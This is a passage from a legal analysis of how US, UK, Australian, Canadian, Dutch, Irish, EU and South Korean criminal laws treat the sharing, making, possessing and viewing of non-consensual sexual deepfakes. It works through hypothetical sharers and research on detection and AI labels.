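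The same method shows how much other clues would add. The comment-thread row uses the forum's error rates from Elmas's study. The last row is for a hypothetical account, half of whose posts are synthetic.

| What the sharer knows about an unlabelled post | Chance that it is synthetic |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6.9% |
| It looks real to him, and he is right 54% of the time | 6% |
| It looks fake to him, and he is right 54% of the time | 8% |
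| It looks fake to him, and he is right 65% of the time | 12% |
| A comment thread as accurate as r/RealOrAI calls it fake | 15% |
| It comes from an account that posts fakes half the time | 40% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that unlabelled fakes are as easy to spot as those in the experiments. They still show why suspicion based on appearance is weak evidence that a post is fake. Real posts are so much more common than fakes that false alarms far outnumber correct detections even when their rate is modest.

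### How labels affect belief and sharing

People tend to infer more from a missing label than the probabilities justify. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents. When only some AI-generated images carried labels, respondents saw the unlabelled content as more authentic.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. When the AI-generated images were labelled, participants were better at rejecting false claims that appeared with them. But they were also more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign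 that the claim was false, although it showed only how the image was made.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern with fact-checking warnings, called the implied truth effect, in which people assume that a post without a warning has passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It may not extend to every format, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI labels on text headlines found no such effect.

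Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the US and the UK for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Labels made participants less willing to share both true and false headlines. The survey experiments on political news posts also found that people were less willing to share labelled posts, even when the claims were true. But Li and Yang found that labels had no significant effect on whether people intended to share written articles, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. All of these results concern what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do.

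People sometimes want to share content even when they suspect it is synthetic. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants were generally less willing to share posts that they thought were AI-generated, but they still reported a high intention to share some posts that they strongly suspected were. A court should therefore not infer that someone was fooled by synthetic content because they shared it.

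Believing the message also does not prove that someone thought the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, or of an influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, most participants relied on the confession when judging the person, including some who believed the warning. The scenarios were fictional, so participants may have taken the video as a clue within the story. Still, someone who shares the election video and insists that the candidate is guilty may know that the confession is synthetic.

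Poor memory also makes it harder to prove what a sharer knew. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a genuine photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the pictures carried a label. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and many thought the genuine photograph was synthetic. If people forget this within one survey, what a sharer remembers months later about whether a post had a label deserves little weight, whichever side it helps.

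### When a sharer should have known

If about half of people looking for fakes miss a well-made one, a court can hardly call Dev negligent for missing one on his phone. But some fakes are much easier to spot than others. Accuracy on individual pictures in Pavão's test ranged from 26% to 87%, so general statistics cannot settle a case about a particular video. Jurors know what the case is about, so showing the video to people who do not would provide better evidence than a juror's impression.

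The missing label does not help either side much. Dev cannot claim that he checked the video just because he saw no label, and a prosecutor cannot claim that the missing label should have alarmed him. Every unlabelled post has some chance of being synthetic, but if awareness of that risk were enough for recklessness, people would be reckless whenever they shared genuine news. Recklessness therefore has to depend on something that sets the particular post apart from other unlabelled posts.

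That is usually context. An account's record of hoaxes is a strong warning because it raises the chance that the content is synthetic before the sharer even looks at it. In the example above, it raised the chance from 7% to 40%. The warning counts against a sharer only if he knew the record or had good reason to check it, and a repost can hide where a video first appeared.

Corrections vary more, from comments that just say "AI!" to ones that link to the original footage. Few people look for that footage on their own. Elmas found that only 4% of the reasoned comments on r/RealOrAI tried to trace the media's source, while 70% discussed what it looked or sounded like. If the comments Chloe read only expressed doubt, they gave her a modest reason to check, but if one linked to the unaltered video, ignoring it would be much harder to excuse.

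An implausible event is the least dependable of these warnings. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the people who watched a deepfake of Barack Obama making a "highly improbable" statement recognised it as untrue. Clark and Lewandowsky note that people are also less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with it, so Dev's dislike of the candidate would make him easier to fool. Real emergencies can also sound implausible. In the false emergency, Dev's failure to make a quick check, such as looking at the town's website, would count against him if he had time to make it.

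People can more easily tell that a picture is synthetic when it contains a visible mark or a glaring error. Even a mark may not be enough, because 14 posts in the four-platform audit carried only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers would not recognise. Neither the sexual video itself nor an AI label on it can show whether the woman consented.

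## Sharing sexual deepfakes: the criminal offences compared

Consent is central to most offences of sharing a sexual deepfake, but legislatures differ on what the sharer must know or believe about consent and whether the sharer must also intend or cause harm. The offences compared here concern images of adults. Sexual images of children come under separate and usually harsher laws.

### Seven offences side by side

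The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* created the US federal offence. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* added section 66B to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales. Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* gave section 474.17A its present form, and Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) extended section 162.1 of its Criminal Code to deepfakes. Texas, the only US state in the comparison, revised its offence through *S.B. No. 441*. Bailie summarises the Dutch and Irish rules.

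| Offence | Conduct | Image | Mental state on consent | Harm | Defences and exceptions | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Publishing online | Intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one | None stated beyond "knowingly publish" | Intended or caused | Reporting; legal, medical, scientific or educational purposes; helping the person shown | 2 years |
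| England and Wales | Giving, showing or making available | Photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, the person in an intimate state | No reasonable belief in consent | Not required | Reasonable excuse; earlier public sharing with consent | 6 months; 2 years for sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification |
| Australia | Transmitting by phone or internet | Sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, the person, altered or not | Knowledge or recklessness, including giving no thought | Not required | Police, court, medical or scientific purposes; conduct a reasonable person would accept | 6 years; 7 if the sharer also made it |
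| Canada | Publishing, distributing, selling, advertising or making available | Intimate recording, or a depiction likely to be mistaken for one | Knowledge or recklessness | Not required | Public good | 10 years |
| Netherlands | Distributing | Sexual image of a person | Knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was made without consent | Alternatively, awareness that publication would be harmful | General defences | 2 years |
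| Ireland | Distributing or publishing | Intimate image, including deepfakes | None stated | Intent or recklessness | General defences | 7 years |
| Texas | Producing or distributing electronically | Realistic fake showing intimate parts or sexual conduct | None stated | Not required | A disclaimer is no defence | 1 year |

The maximum sentences do not follow the degree of fault. In England, a sharer who carelessly assumed consent faces at most six months in prison, unless he shared the video for sexual gratification. In Australia, the maximum is six years both for someone who knew there was no consent and for someone who never thought about it.

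England's basic offence replaced one that required an intention to cause distress. 5KBW, a barristers' chambers, reports a view that this requirement kept prosecutions low. *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026) dates Canada's offence to 2014. It covered only a "visual recording" of a person, which left out images that software had generated from scratch. Parliament extended the offence to those images and raised the maximum sentence from five years to ten, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16*. Most of the reforms took effect on 18 July 2026.

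### What "knowingly publish" covers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery of an adult if four conditions hold:

1. The person shown did not consent to the publication.
2. The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
3. What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused the person harm.

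"Knowingly" plainly applies to the act of publishing. It is less clear whether the defendant must also know that consent is missing and that the image is fake. The Congressional Research Service says that "knowingly" typically requires actual awareness of "the nature of the material", though courts have sometimes accepted wilful blindness. "The nature of the material" could mean the sexual content, the fakery or both.

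On consent, *X-Citement Video* favours the defendant. The statute in that case, like the Take It Down Act, put "knowingly" before the verb and the disputed fact in a later "if" clause, and the Supreme Court still required knowledge of that fact. Miers (2025) sharply criticises the Act in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* but also reads it as requiring knowledge that consent is missing. On that reading, someone who had permission to publish and received no notice of its withdrawal would probably not be liable.

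The Act defines consent as an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, so silence is not enough. A sharer who knows that nobody asked the woman therefore knows that she has not consented.

The wording of the offence suggests that the sharer must know the material is a forgery, but its purpose does not require this. In ordinary English, someone who "knowingly publishes a digital forgery" knows that it is a forgery. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), when it held that a person who used a false identity number must have known that the number belonged to somebody else. But publishing a genuine intimate video without consent is also a crime, so guilt does not depend on whether the video is forged, and under the reasoning in *X-Citement Video* the sharer need not have known that it was. The first federal cases are unlikely to settle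 the point, because the defendants Beck describes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* are a persistent harasser and two alleged large-scale uploaders.

The exception for public concern offers little protection to anyone who shares the video of a private individual. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, points out that the Act does not define "public concern". Greeno instead uses the Supreme Court's broad meaning, which includes any political or social matter of concern to the community. Greeno's example is a commentator who shows clips from a sexual deepfake that one politician made of a rival. Miers worries that prosecutors will have too much freedom to decide what qualifies.

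### Harm without an intention to harm

The harm condition can also be met if the publication causes harm, and this alternative specifies no mental state. Suppose Ben posts the video as a joke, expecting only laughter, and the woman loses her job over it. The condition is met because the publication caused her financial and probably psychological harm, even though he did not intend any.

His lawyer could ask the court to read a mental state into the alternative. Requiring intention would make the alternative redundant, because intended harm already satisfies the condition. Requiring recklessness would leave it some purpose, but the presumption in *X-Citement Video* offers weak support for that reading, because knowingly publishing a sexual fake without consent is hardly innocent conduct.

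Miers objects that a publisher's liability can depend on a post's effects even if he acted in good faith, and that the Act does not specify whose harm counts. The second objection is correct only for the alternative based on intended harm, because the Act requires harm caused by the publication to fall on the person shown.

Ms. Magazine's *How the Take It Down Act Tackles Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn* raises the opposite concern, that victims will struggle to document emotional distress or a career setback and trace it to the publication. Tracing it to one repost among thousands would be even harder. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug user's death, the Supreme Court held that a law punishing conduct from which death "results" ordinarily applies only if the death would not have happened without that conduct. If courts applied the same test here, a late sharer such as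 Dev would often avoid liability under the alternative that requires proof that the publication caused harm. He would be more likely to be liable if the woman's employer followed him and had not seen the video elsewhere.

### Whether a visible label takes an image outside the offence

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an intimate image made or altered by software is a digital forgery if a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" could not distinguish it from an authentic depiction. If a banner across the image reads "AI-generated", the defence can argue that a reasonable person could tell the difference. It could also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

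The prosecution would answer that the test concerns how the person looks, and that a banner does not make her face or body less lifelike. Miers also reads the definition as applying whether or not any viewer believed the image was real.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on victims' civil claims that was before the U.S. Congress in 2024, used the same definition but would have settled the matter by adding that an image remains a forgery regardless of any label, disclosure or context. The version that the Senate passed in January 2026 has a similar clause. A defendant could argue that Congress deliberately left such a clause out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although wording in a separate bill is weak evidence of what the TAKE IT DOWN Act means. The defence argument is plausible if the label is a large, legible banner but poor if it is a small symbol that many viewers would miss.

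Even if the argument succeeds, it protects only Ana's labelled file. The copy Ben cropped still falls within the definition, as do the copies that Chloe and Dev reposted. Ana could also argue that she did not "publish" the video by sending it to one person. The Congressional Research Service considers that reading possible, but notes that a federal court has treated direct messages as publishing under another section of the same statute.

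Elsewhere, the effect of a label depends on how each legislature defined the image:

- **Texas** expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defence.
- **Australia** does not require the material to look authentic, and its statute makes it irrelevant whether someone used technology to create or alter it.
- **England and Wales** include computer-made images that appear to be photographs. A photorealistic picture still looks like a photograph with a label in the corner.
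- **Canada** gives the defendant the best argument, because the depiction must be "likely to be mistaken" for a recording of the person, and a prominent label makes that mistake less likely.

The Canadian test is poorly suited to the harm it is meant to address. As Härtlein observed of labelled celebrity deepfakes, the intrusion remains even when nobody is deceived.

### Careless, thoughtless and reckless sharers

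England, Australia and Canada all require the sharer to be at fault about consent, but they treat mistakes differently. Suppose a man reposts a video because he sincerely believes, from the woman's smile, that she is happy for people to see it. In England, he is guilty if the jury finds that belief unreasonable. In Australia and Canada, his belief protects him if he did not recognise a risk that she had not consented.

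Suppose a man shares a sexual deepfake of a woman without thinking about whether she consents. He is guilty in England because he has no belief, reasonable or otherwise, that she consents. He is also guilty in Australia, where recklessness "includes not giving any thought" to whether the person consents. Australian law can therefore be harder on him than on someone who considered the question and unreasonably concluded that she consented. He has a better chance of acquittal in Canada, where courts normally treat recklessness as seeing a risk and taking it anyway.

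The English offences also differ by motive. If Ben shares the video to cause the woman alarm, distress or humiliation, the prosecution need only prove that he intended this and that she did not consent. Whether he reasonably believed she had consented is then irrelevant.

Sharing a video that is already public can still be an offence. The English exemption for earlier public sharing applies only if the person shown consented to that sharing, or the later sharer reasonably believes she did. Dev cannot rely on it simply because Chloe posted the video before him. Sharing for a good reason may be lawful, but the burden of proof varies. In England, a person accused of the basic offence must prove that he had a reasonable excuse. In Australia, the accused only has to point to evidence that an exception applies, and the prosecution then has to disprove it.

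The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes further changes to section 66B, but these had not come into force by July 2026. They would apply an existing rule under which certain deceptions conclusively rule out consent. They would also put the basic offence under a special time limit for prosecutions, which could help when a victim discovers a video long after someone shared it.

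### Knowledge of the making, or of the harm

One branch of the Dutch offence depends on how the image was made. It suits deepfakes well, because the wrong often begins with the making, but is less suited to leaked recordings, where the person filmed may have agreed to the filming but not to the release. The other branch covers such leaks if the distributor knows that publication would be harmful.

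Ireland's more serious offence applies to people who intend harm or are reckless about causing it. Someone who sends an intimate video to a group chat while thinking "this will ruin her if it gets out" is reckless even if he hopes it stays private. A lesser offence, with a maximum of 12 months in prison, covers sharing without consent that causes harm or distress. It does not expressly require the sharer to have intended or foreseen that effect.

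### The EU directive and people who only reshare

Article 5 of EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets minimum rules for national criminal law. Member states must punish anyone who intentionally makes intimate images accessible to the public without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. A separate part of the article covers "producing, manipulating or altering and subsequently making accessible to the public" material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities.

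Because the word "subsequently" joins the two steps, the natural reading is that the limb covers a person who makes or alters a deepfake and then publishes it, but not one who only reshares somebody else's. Ana made the video but sent it only to Ben, so she may not have made it accessible to the public. Ben cropped out the label and then posted the video. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough, although removing a label does not create the false sexual content. Chloe and Dev only reposted the video, so on that reading the limb does not cover them.

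A court might apply the limb on intimate images to people who share fakes they did not make, since that limb does not require the sharer to have made the material. It applies to images "depicting" sexual activities or a person's intimate parts, and a lifelike fake arguably depicts both. But if it covered fakes generally, the separate limb on manipulated material would be largely redundant. The manipulated-material limb also refers to sexually explicit activities but not intimate parts, so even the maker of a synthetic nude may fall outside it.

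Member states must comply by 14 June 2027. They may go further than Article 5, as the Netherlands and Ireland already do by punishing people who distribute images that others made. If a state only copied Article 5 into its own code, the new offence might not cover most of the people who distribute a deepfake.

### How the offences apply to Ben, Chloe and Dev

The results below assume that none of the three had any reason to think the woman had consented, and that no defence applies. Dev believes the video is a genuine leaked recording.

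| | Ben knows it is fake | Chloe suspects it is fake | Dev believes it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Probably guilty, if he intended or caused harm | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| England and Wales | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Australia | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Canada | Guilty if at least reckless about consent | Guilty if at least reckless about consent | Guilty if at least reckless about consent |
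| Netherlands | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Ireland, serious offence | Guilty if at least reckless about harm | Guilty if at least reckless about harm | Guilty if at least reckless about harm |
| Texas | Probably guilty | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Dev's mistake does not help him in England, Australia or Canada because a single offence covers both real and synthetic images, and he can hardly claim to believe that the woman agreed to the release of a recording he thought was leaked. In the Netherlands, this belief suggests he was aware that publication would harm her. The same awareness would make him reckless in Ireland.

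Chloe's doubts matter little for the same reason. If the video is real, it looks like a private recording, and if it is fake, someone has probably put a real woman into a sexual scene without asking her. Neither possibility gives Chloe reason to think the woman consented. The offences concern consent, so it makes little difference if Chloe decided that the fakery was none of her business.

Dev could more easily avoid liability under the American offences because they treat real and synthetic images separately. If "knowingly" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires knowledge that the image is forged, he did not meet that requirement. The parallel offence for authentic images may not apply either. It requires that someone obtained or created the image in circumstances where the person shown could expect privacy, and a fabricated scene has no such circumstances. The Congressional Research Service suggests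 that the two categories of image may overlap, but an overlap would not satisfy the privacy requirement.

Prosecutors also can't easily charge him with attempting to publish an authentic image, because the United States has no general federal offence of attempt and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not create one for this crime. Chloe might escape conviction too, because she suspected the image was forged but did not know it, and she took no deliberate step to avoid finding out.

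It would be odd if Ben could go to prison while Dev, who thought he was exposing a real woman's private recording, went free. A court could avoid this result by holding that a publisher need only know that the video is intimate and that the woman did not consent. That reading would still protect somebody who sincerely believed she had consented.

Texas raises a similar problem because its deepfake offence is also separate from its offence for real intimate images. The deepfake offence applies if, "without the effective consent" of the person apparently shown, someone "knowingly produces or distributes" deepfake media. Because the consent phrase comes before "knowingly", the defendant has a weaker grammatical argument than under the federal Act that "knowingly" applies to consent. However, in *Ex parte Jones*, the state's highest criminal court read a requirement of knowledge or recklessness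 about consent into the offence for real images, and it could do the same here. It would still be unclear whether Dev must also know that the media is fake.

### When a mistake does help

Dev is better placed if he believes that the woman published the video herself. Suppose he finds it on a subscription site, on an account that an impostor set up in her name. In Australia and Canada, he lacks the required mental state unless he recognised a risk that the account was false. In England, his belief must be reasonable, and a convincing account would support it better than a repost headed "leaked". In the United States, he would argue that he did not know consent was missing. In each case, his belief about consent exonerates him, even though it rests on his belief that the video is real.

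Believing that a video is fake sometimes helps the defendant more. Chloe might think that the software invented the woman, so there was nobody to ask for consent. A Canadian prosecutor would then have to show that Chloe realised the woman might be real. An Australian prosecutor could argue that Chloe gave no thought to consent, but she would reply that she had thought about the woman and concluded that she did not exist. The English offence is stricter, because Chloe would need a reasonable belief that the woman consented, and she has no belief about consent. She could try to prove a reasonable excuse, but that excuse would be weaker if she had read a comment naming the woman before reposting the video.

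## Making, possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes without sharing them

If Ana had kept the sexual video on her laptop, most of the offences compared above would not apply to her, because they cover only sharing. According to Bailie, a smaller but growing number of jurisdictions also punish people who make sexual deepfakes or ask someone to make them. South Korea also punishes people who only watch them.

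### Why lawmakers punish a file that nobody has shared

An offence of sharing applies only once copies have begun to spread. By then it may be impossible to delete them all, and the person shown may already have suffered. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a study of deepfake sex crimes in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, uses the term "anxiety harm" for the fear that a sexual image exists, or that someone is keeping it or will release it. Some offenders exploit this fear by threatening to release images they do not have.

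Motive was also hard to prove. Until 2024, the Korean offence of making a sexual deepfake required a purpose of distributing it, so a maker could argue that he had made it for himself. That argument is no defence if the offence is making the image without consent.

Knowledge is also easier to prove against a maker than against a sharer. Ana chose the photographs, typed the instruction and looked at the result, so she can hardly claim she thought the video was real. She also knows whether she asked the woman's permission, whereas Dev had only the finished file. Prompts, uploads and payment records can connect a maker to a fake, although she can still claim someone else used her account. Detection is harder than proving knowledge, because the victim has no public post to find if the file stays on a laptop.

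Other people can end up seeing a realistic sexual deepfake that its maker meant to keep private, since he may change his mind, lose his laptop or fall out with the person shown. This risk weakens the objection that a picture nobody else sees is close to a private fantasy, which the law leaves alone. The objection is stronger for a crude drawing, which nobody would mistake for a record of the person's body.

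### Making and requesting in England and Wales

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making an intimate image of another adult and of requesting one. They came into force in February 2026. On Bailie's summary, the prosecution must prove three things:

1. The accused intentionally created or requested the image.
2. The person shown did not consent.
3. The accused did not reasonably believe that the person consented.

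The prosecution need not prove a motive, so Ana would be guilty whether she wanted to humiliate the woman, please Ben or test the software. As with the basic English offence of sharing, a sincere but unreasonable belief in consent would not protect her. Only a magistrates' court, which sits without a jury, can try these offences.

If Ben asked Ana for the video, he committed the requesting offence, even if she had refused. Chloe and Dev neither made nor requested anything, so these offences do not apply to them. A user who asks for a holiday picture and unexpectedly receives a nude one should also be protected, because the offences require a person to act "intentionally". If he then repeats the prompt because he liked the result, he can no longer claim that the new image was accidental.

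Other legislatures differ on which acts they punish. In the Netherlands, producing or possessing a sexual image of someone without that person's knowledge or consent carries up to one year in prison. The Australian state of Victoria punishes production with up to three years. In Florida, wilfully generating or soliciting an altered sexual depiction of an identifiable person without consent carries up to five years. Florida also punishes possession, but only if the possessor intends to promote the image maliciously.

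A country may not need a separate offence for people who commission deepfakes. Seoul Shinmun's *여친은 공공재”… 연인 사진으로 음란물 만든 그놈들* (2026) describes a man who allegedly posted photographs of a former girlfriend in a Telegram chat room and ordered deepfakes of her 19 times. Korean prosecutors charged him under the offence of making and distributing sexual fakes. He also faces allegations of threats and distribution, so the case may not show how a court would treat someone who only ordered a deepfake.

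### South Korea's 2024 reform

In 2024, South Koreans learned that students had been making sexual deepfakes of classmates and teachers. The National Assembly responded by rewriting Article 14-2 of the country's special statute on sexual crimes. Baek and Park set out the old and new texts, which differ as follows:

| Conduct | Before the reform | Since 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years in prison, if the maker had a purpose of distribution | Up to 7 years, whatever the purpose |
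| Distributing | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence in this article | Up to 3 years |

For all of these except distribution for profit, the court can impose a fine instead of prison.

Kim (2026), in *동료 얼굴로 딥페이크 1000개 이상 만든 中 유학생⋯징역 3년 구형*, reports that a trial court sentenced a Chinese graduate student to 18 months in prison for making 1,141 deepfakes of seven people, including colleagues in his laboratory, over six months. On appeal, his lawyer asked for leniency, arguing that nothing suggested he had distributed the images. Before the reform, a lack of evidence that he made the images to distribute them could have defeated the charge. Prosecutors have asked for three years, and the appeal court is due to rule on 15 December 2026.

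On 25 September 2024, the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" to the new offence of possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes. Members worried that people who stored or watched a deepfake without realising what it was could face investigation or punishment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). Others thought the word would clash with existing law and legal terminology. The opposition proposed deleting it before the plenary session the next day. The Assembly agreed and passed the bill by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

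### Whether an unknowing viewer can be guilty

The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded from the deletion of the word "knowingly" that the law can punish people who do not know they are watching a deepfake. Another news report, *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), still described the bill as aimed at people who knowingly view such material. The enacted text does not contain the word, but Korea's general rules on intention also apply.

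Article 13 of the *Criminal Act* (1953) exempts people who were unaware of the facts that make up an offence, unless a statute specifically provides otherwise. Article 14 allows courts to punish negligence only where a statute provides for it. Article 8 extends these rules to crimes in other statutes, such as the one on sexual crimes, and the viewing offence makes no exception to them. A person who had no idea that a video was a sexual fake should therefore be acquitted, and the newspaper's conclusion is almost certainly wrong.

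A prosecutor could argue that the absence of "knowingly" from Article 14-2 must mean something, because Korean legislators sometimes write the requirement down. The older child-protection statute that the Supreme Court applied in *2021도4265* (2023), for example, punished people who possessed child pornography "knowing" what it was. But Article 14 of the same statute on sexual crimes is a closer comparison, and it also omits the word. It punishes possessing or viewing real sexual footage that someone filmed or shared illegally. If the Assembly had kept "knowingly" for deepfakes alone, defendants and prosecutors could have argued about whether the offence for real footage required less. This is probably the clash that the opponents had in mind.

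The word "knowingly" would not necessarily have protected people who only suspected that a video was fake. Korean courts recognise a form of intention much like dolus eventualis. The Supreme Court has accepted that a person who suspects goods might be stolen can meet the knowledge requirement for receiving stolen goods. Chloe, who thought the video might well be fake and watched it anyway, could therefore be guilty with or without the word "knowingly" in the law.

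Dev did not know that the video was fake, which should rule out the deepfake offence. But he believed it was real footage that someone had leaked illegally, and Korea punishes viewing such footage just as severely. Since the statute also covers attempts, a prosecutor might charge him with attempting the offence he thought he was committing, though it is uncertain whether a court would accept the charge.

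One recent ruling offers slight support for the view that Article 14-2 requires intention. A district office employee used AI to make pictures in which he and a colleague appeared to be a couple, and posted them on his profile four times. Park Jeong-min (2026), in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형*, reports that he argued the pictures were not sexually humiliating and that he had not intended them to be. The judge rejected this and fined him, explaining that a picture can be sexually humiliating without nudity if tight clothing shows the shape of the body. The court considered his argument about intention on its merits, but he had made the pictures himself, so it is unclear from the ruling how the court would treat someone who only viewed them.

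A viewer who knows what he is watching but thinks it harmless is in a weaker position. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* reported that when the cabinet approved the reform, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said many offenders were teenagers who did not realise how serious the offence was. Two years later, Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) covered a forum in Seoul where speakers wanted to correct offenders' belief that a fake image harms nobody. A teenager who believes this still knows that he is looking at a sexual fake of a classmate, so he cannot rely on Article 13. Korean law excuses ignorance of the law only if he had reasonable grounds for it.

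The committee's worry about investigations is harder to dismiss. Police who find a deepfake on someone's phone can't tell from the file alone what that person knew, and they may seize the phone to find out. Restoring the word "knowingly" would not have prevented such seizures.

### Acquittals over composite images and fictional people

Korea's child-protection statute carries much heavier sentences than Article 14-2, with minimum prison terms of five years for making child sexual exploitation material and one year for buying, possessing or viewing it. Prosecutors have tried to apply the statute to composites that use the faces of real minors. In *2024도17801* (2025), the defendant had put a minor's face on an unknown woman's body. The Supreme Court held that a composite does not count as material in which a real child appears, because it shows an image that the maker created.

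A composite can still fall under the statute if it contains a "representation" that is clearly recognisable as a child and shows sexual conduct. To decide this, courts must consider the figure's apparent age, the person's real age and identity, the image's origin and the setting. The images in this case did not meet the statutory definition, so the Court upheld the acquittal on the child-protection charge, but the defendant's conviction under Article 14-2 stood.

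A buyer in Cheonan fared better in June 2026. The man, in his twenties, had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for composites of underage celebrities' faces on other women's naked bodies. The Herald reports that the court acquitted him of possessing child sexual exploitation material for these reasons:

- No real child appeared in the images.
- Membership of an idol group did not make it common knowledge that the celebrities were under 19.
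- The composites were so poor that viewers could easily recognise them as fabricated.

The first reason follows the Supreme Court's ruling but does not rule out a recognisable representation of a child, which the second reason addresses. The third is less convincing, because even a clumsy composite can be clearly recognisable as a picture of a child. Article 14-2 would have suited the case better, since it requires neither that the person shown be a particular age nor that the fake be convincing. But its possession offence could apply only if he still had the images after the reform took effect.

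In a case in Goyang, a court acquitted a man accused of distributing sexual deepfakes because the evidence did not establish that any of the women depicted existed. Prosecutors alleged that he had posted AI-generated pictures of naked women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that the women were not real (Jung, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*).

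A bill that reached a subcommittee of the National Assembly in 2026 would close this gap. It would cover sexual images of fictional people whom viewers could mistake for real ones, and set the same maximum penalties as Article 14-2 for making, distributing, possessing and viewing them. Prosecutors would no longer have to find the woman in the picture, and a viewer could no longer defend himself by saying he thought she was invented. But an invented woman can't refuse consent or fear exposure, so supporters need a justification other than protecting the person depicted, such as the difficulty of telling real victims from fictional people.

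Baek and Park identify a different gap involving real people. Article 14-2 applies to someone who edits or processes an existing picture, video or recording of a person. If someone uses software to generate a likeness of his neighbour from a verbal description, without a source photograph, the article may not cover the result, even if people recognise her. It also does not cover someone who posts a woman's ordinary photograph beside a sex video of somebody else to suggest that she is in it.

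### Damages when nobody has seen the file

Two Korean courts have awarded damages for deepfakes without evidence that anyone had distributed them. Korean Law Demystified!'s *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough* summarises the cases, which two women brought separately against the same man. In mid-2024 he used a Telegram bot to make eight videos with the first woman's face and saved them to an external hard drive. A criminal court sentenced him to five years in prison before the civil rulings.

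The Seoul Central District Court awarded one woman 8 million won (roughly $5,800) in May 2026, and the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the other 12 million won (roughly $8,600) in July. Both courts relied on the findings of the criminal judgment. They held that living with the possibility of distribution was already a real psychological injury, so the women could recover damages before anyone released the videos.

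The man had saved the videos intending to distribute them, which made the women's fear well founded. A maker who never meant to show anyone could argue that the risk was smaller, although the person shown could not verify this. The reasoning also depends on her knowing that the file exists. If she never finds out, she has no anxiety for a court to compensate, and her claim would have to rest on the violation itself.

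### Objections to punishing possession and viewing

People can receive a deepfake without wanting it, for example when a member of a group chat posts one and the app automatically saves it to everyone's phone. Under Article 13, a recipient who does not know that he has the file should not be guilty of possessing it. In *2023도11395* (2025), a case about illegally filmed material, the Supreme Court treated possession as a continuing offence that lasts until the person's control of the file ends. If the same approach applies to deepfakes, someone who discovers one and decides to keep it can become guilty at that point. The ruling did not concern accidental receipt, so it does not establish how quickly a recipient must delete the file.

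Automatic software is a weaker excuse for someone who chose to download a file than for someone whose phone saves whatever his friends send. The Asia Business Daily's *Automatic Sharing of Torrent Pornography "I Didn't Know" Does Not Work* describes a man who downloaded secretly filmed videos with Torrent, a program that passes downloaded files on to other users. An appeal court in Gwangju overturned his acquittal and fined him for distribution.

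An offence limited to possession can miss people who watch material online without saving it. In *Child and Adolescent Pornography 'Link Storage'*, Heo reports on a man who bought a link to a Telegram room containing 211 items of child sexual abuse material. The Supreme Court upheld his acquittal because keeping a link did not amount to possessing the material. But viewing is harder to prove than possession, since a record that a page loaded does not show that anyone looked at it or understood what it was.

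Some people have good reasons to view sexual deepfakes, such as a parent trying to find out what has happened to a child or a moderator who must see a post to remove it. Article 14-2 has no express exception for them, so they would have to rely on the general defence for justifiable acts. But a blanket exemption would be too wide. Baek and Park list school staff who indiscriminately watch reported footage among the people who cause victims further harm. They also advise anyone who finds such material to contact a support centre or the police rather than the person shown, because repeated messages from acquaintances are distressing.

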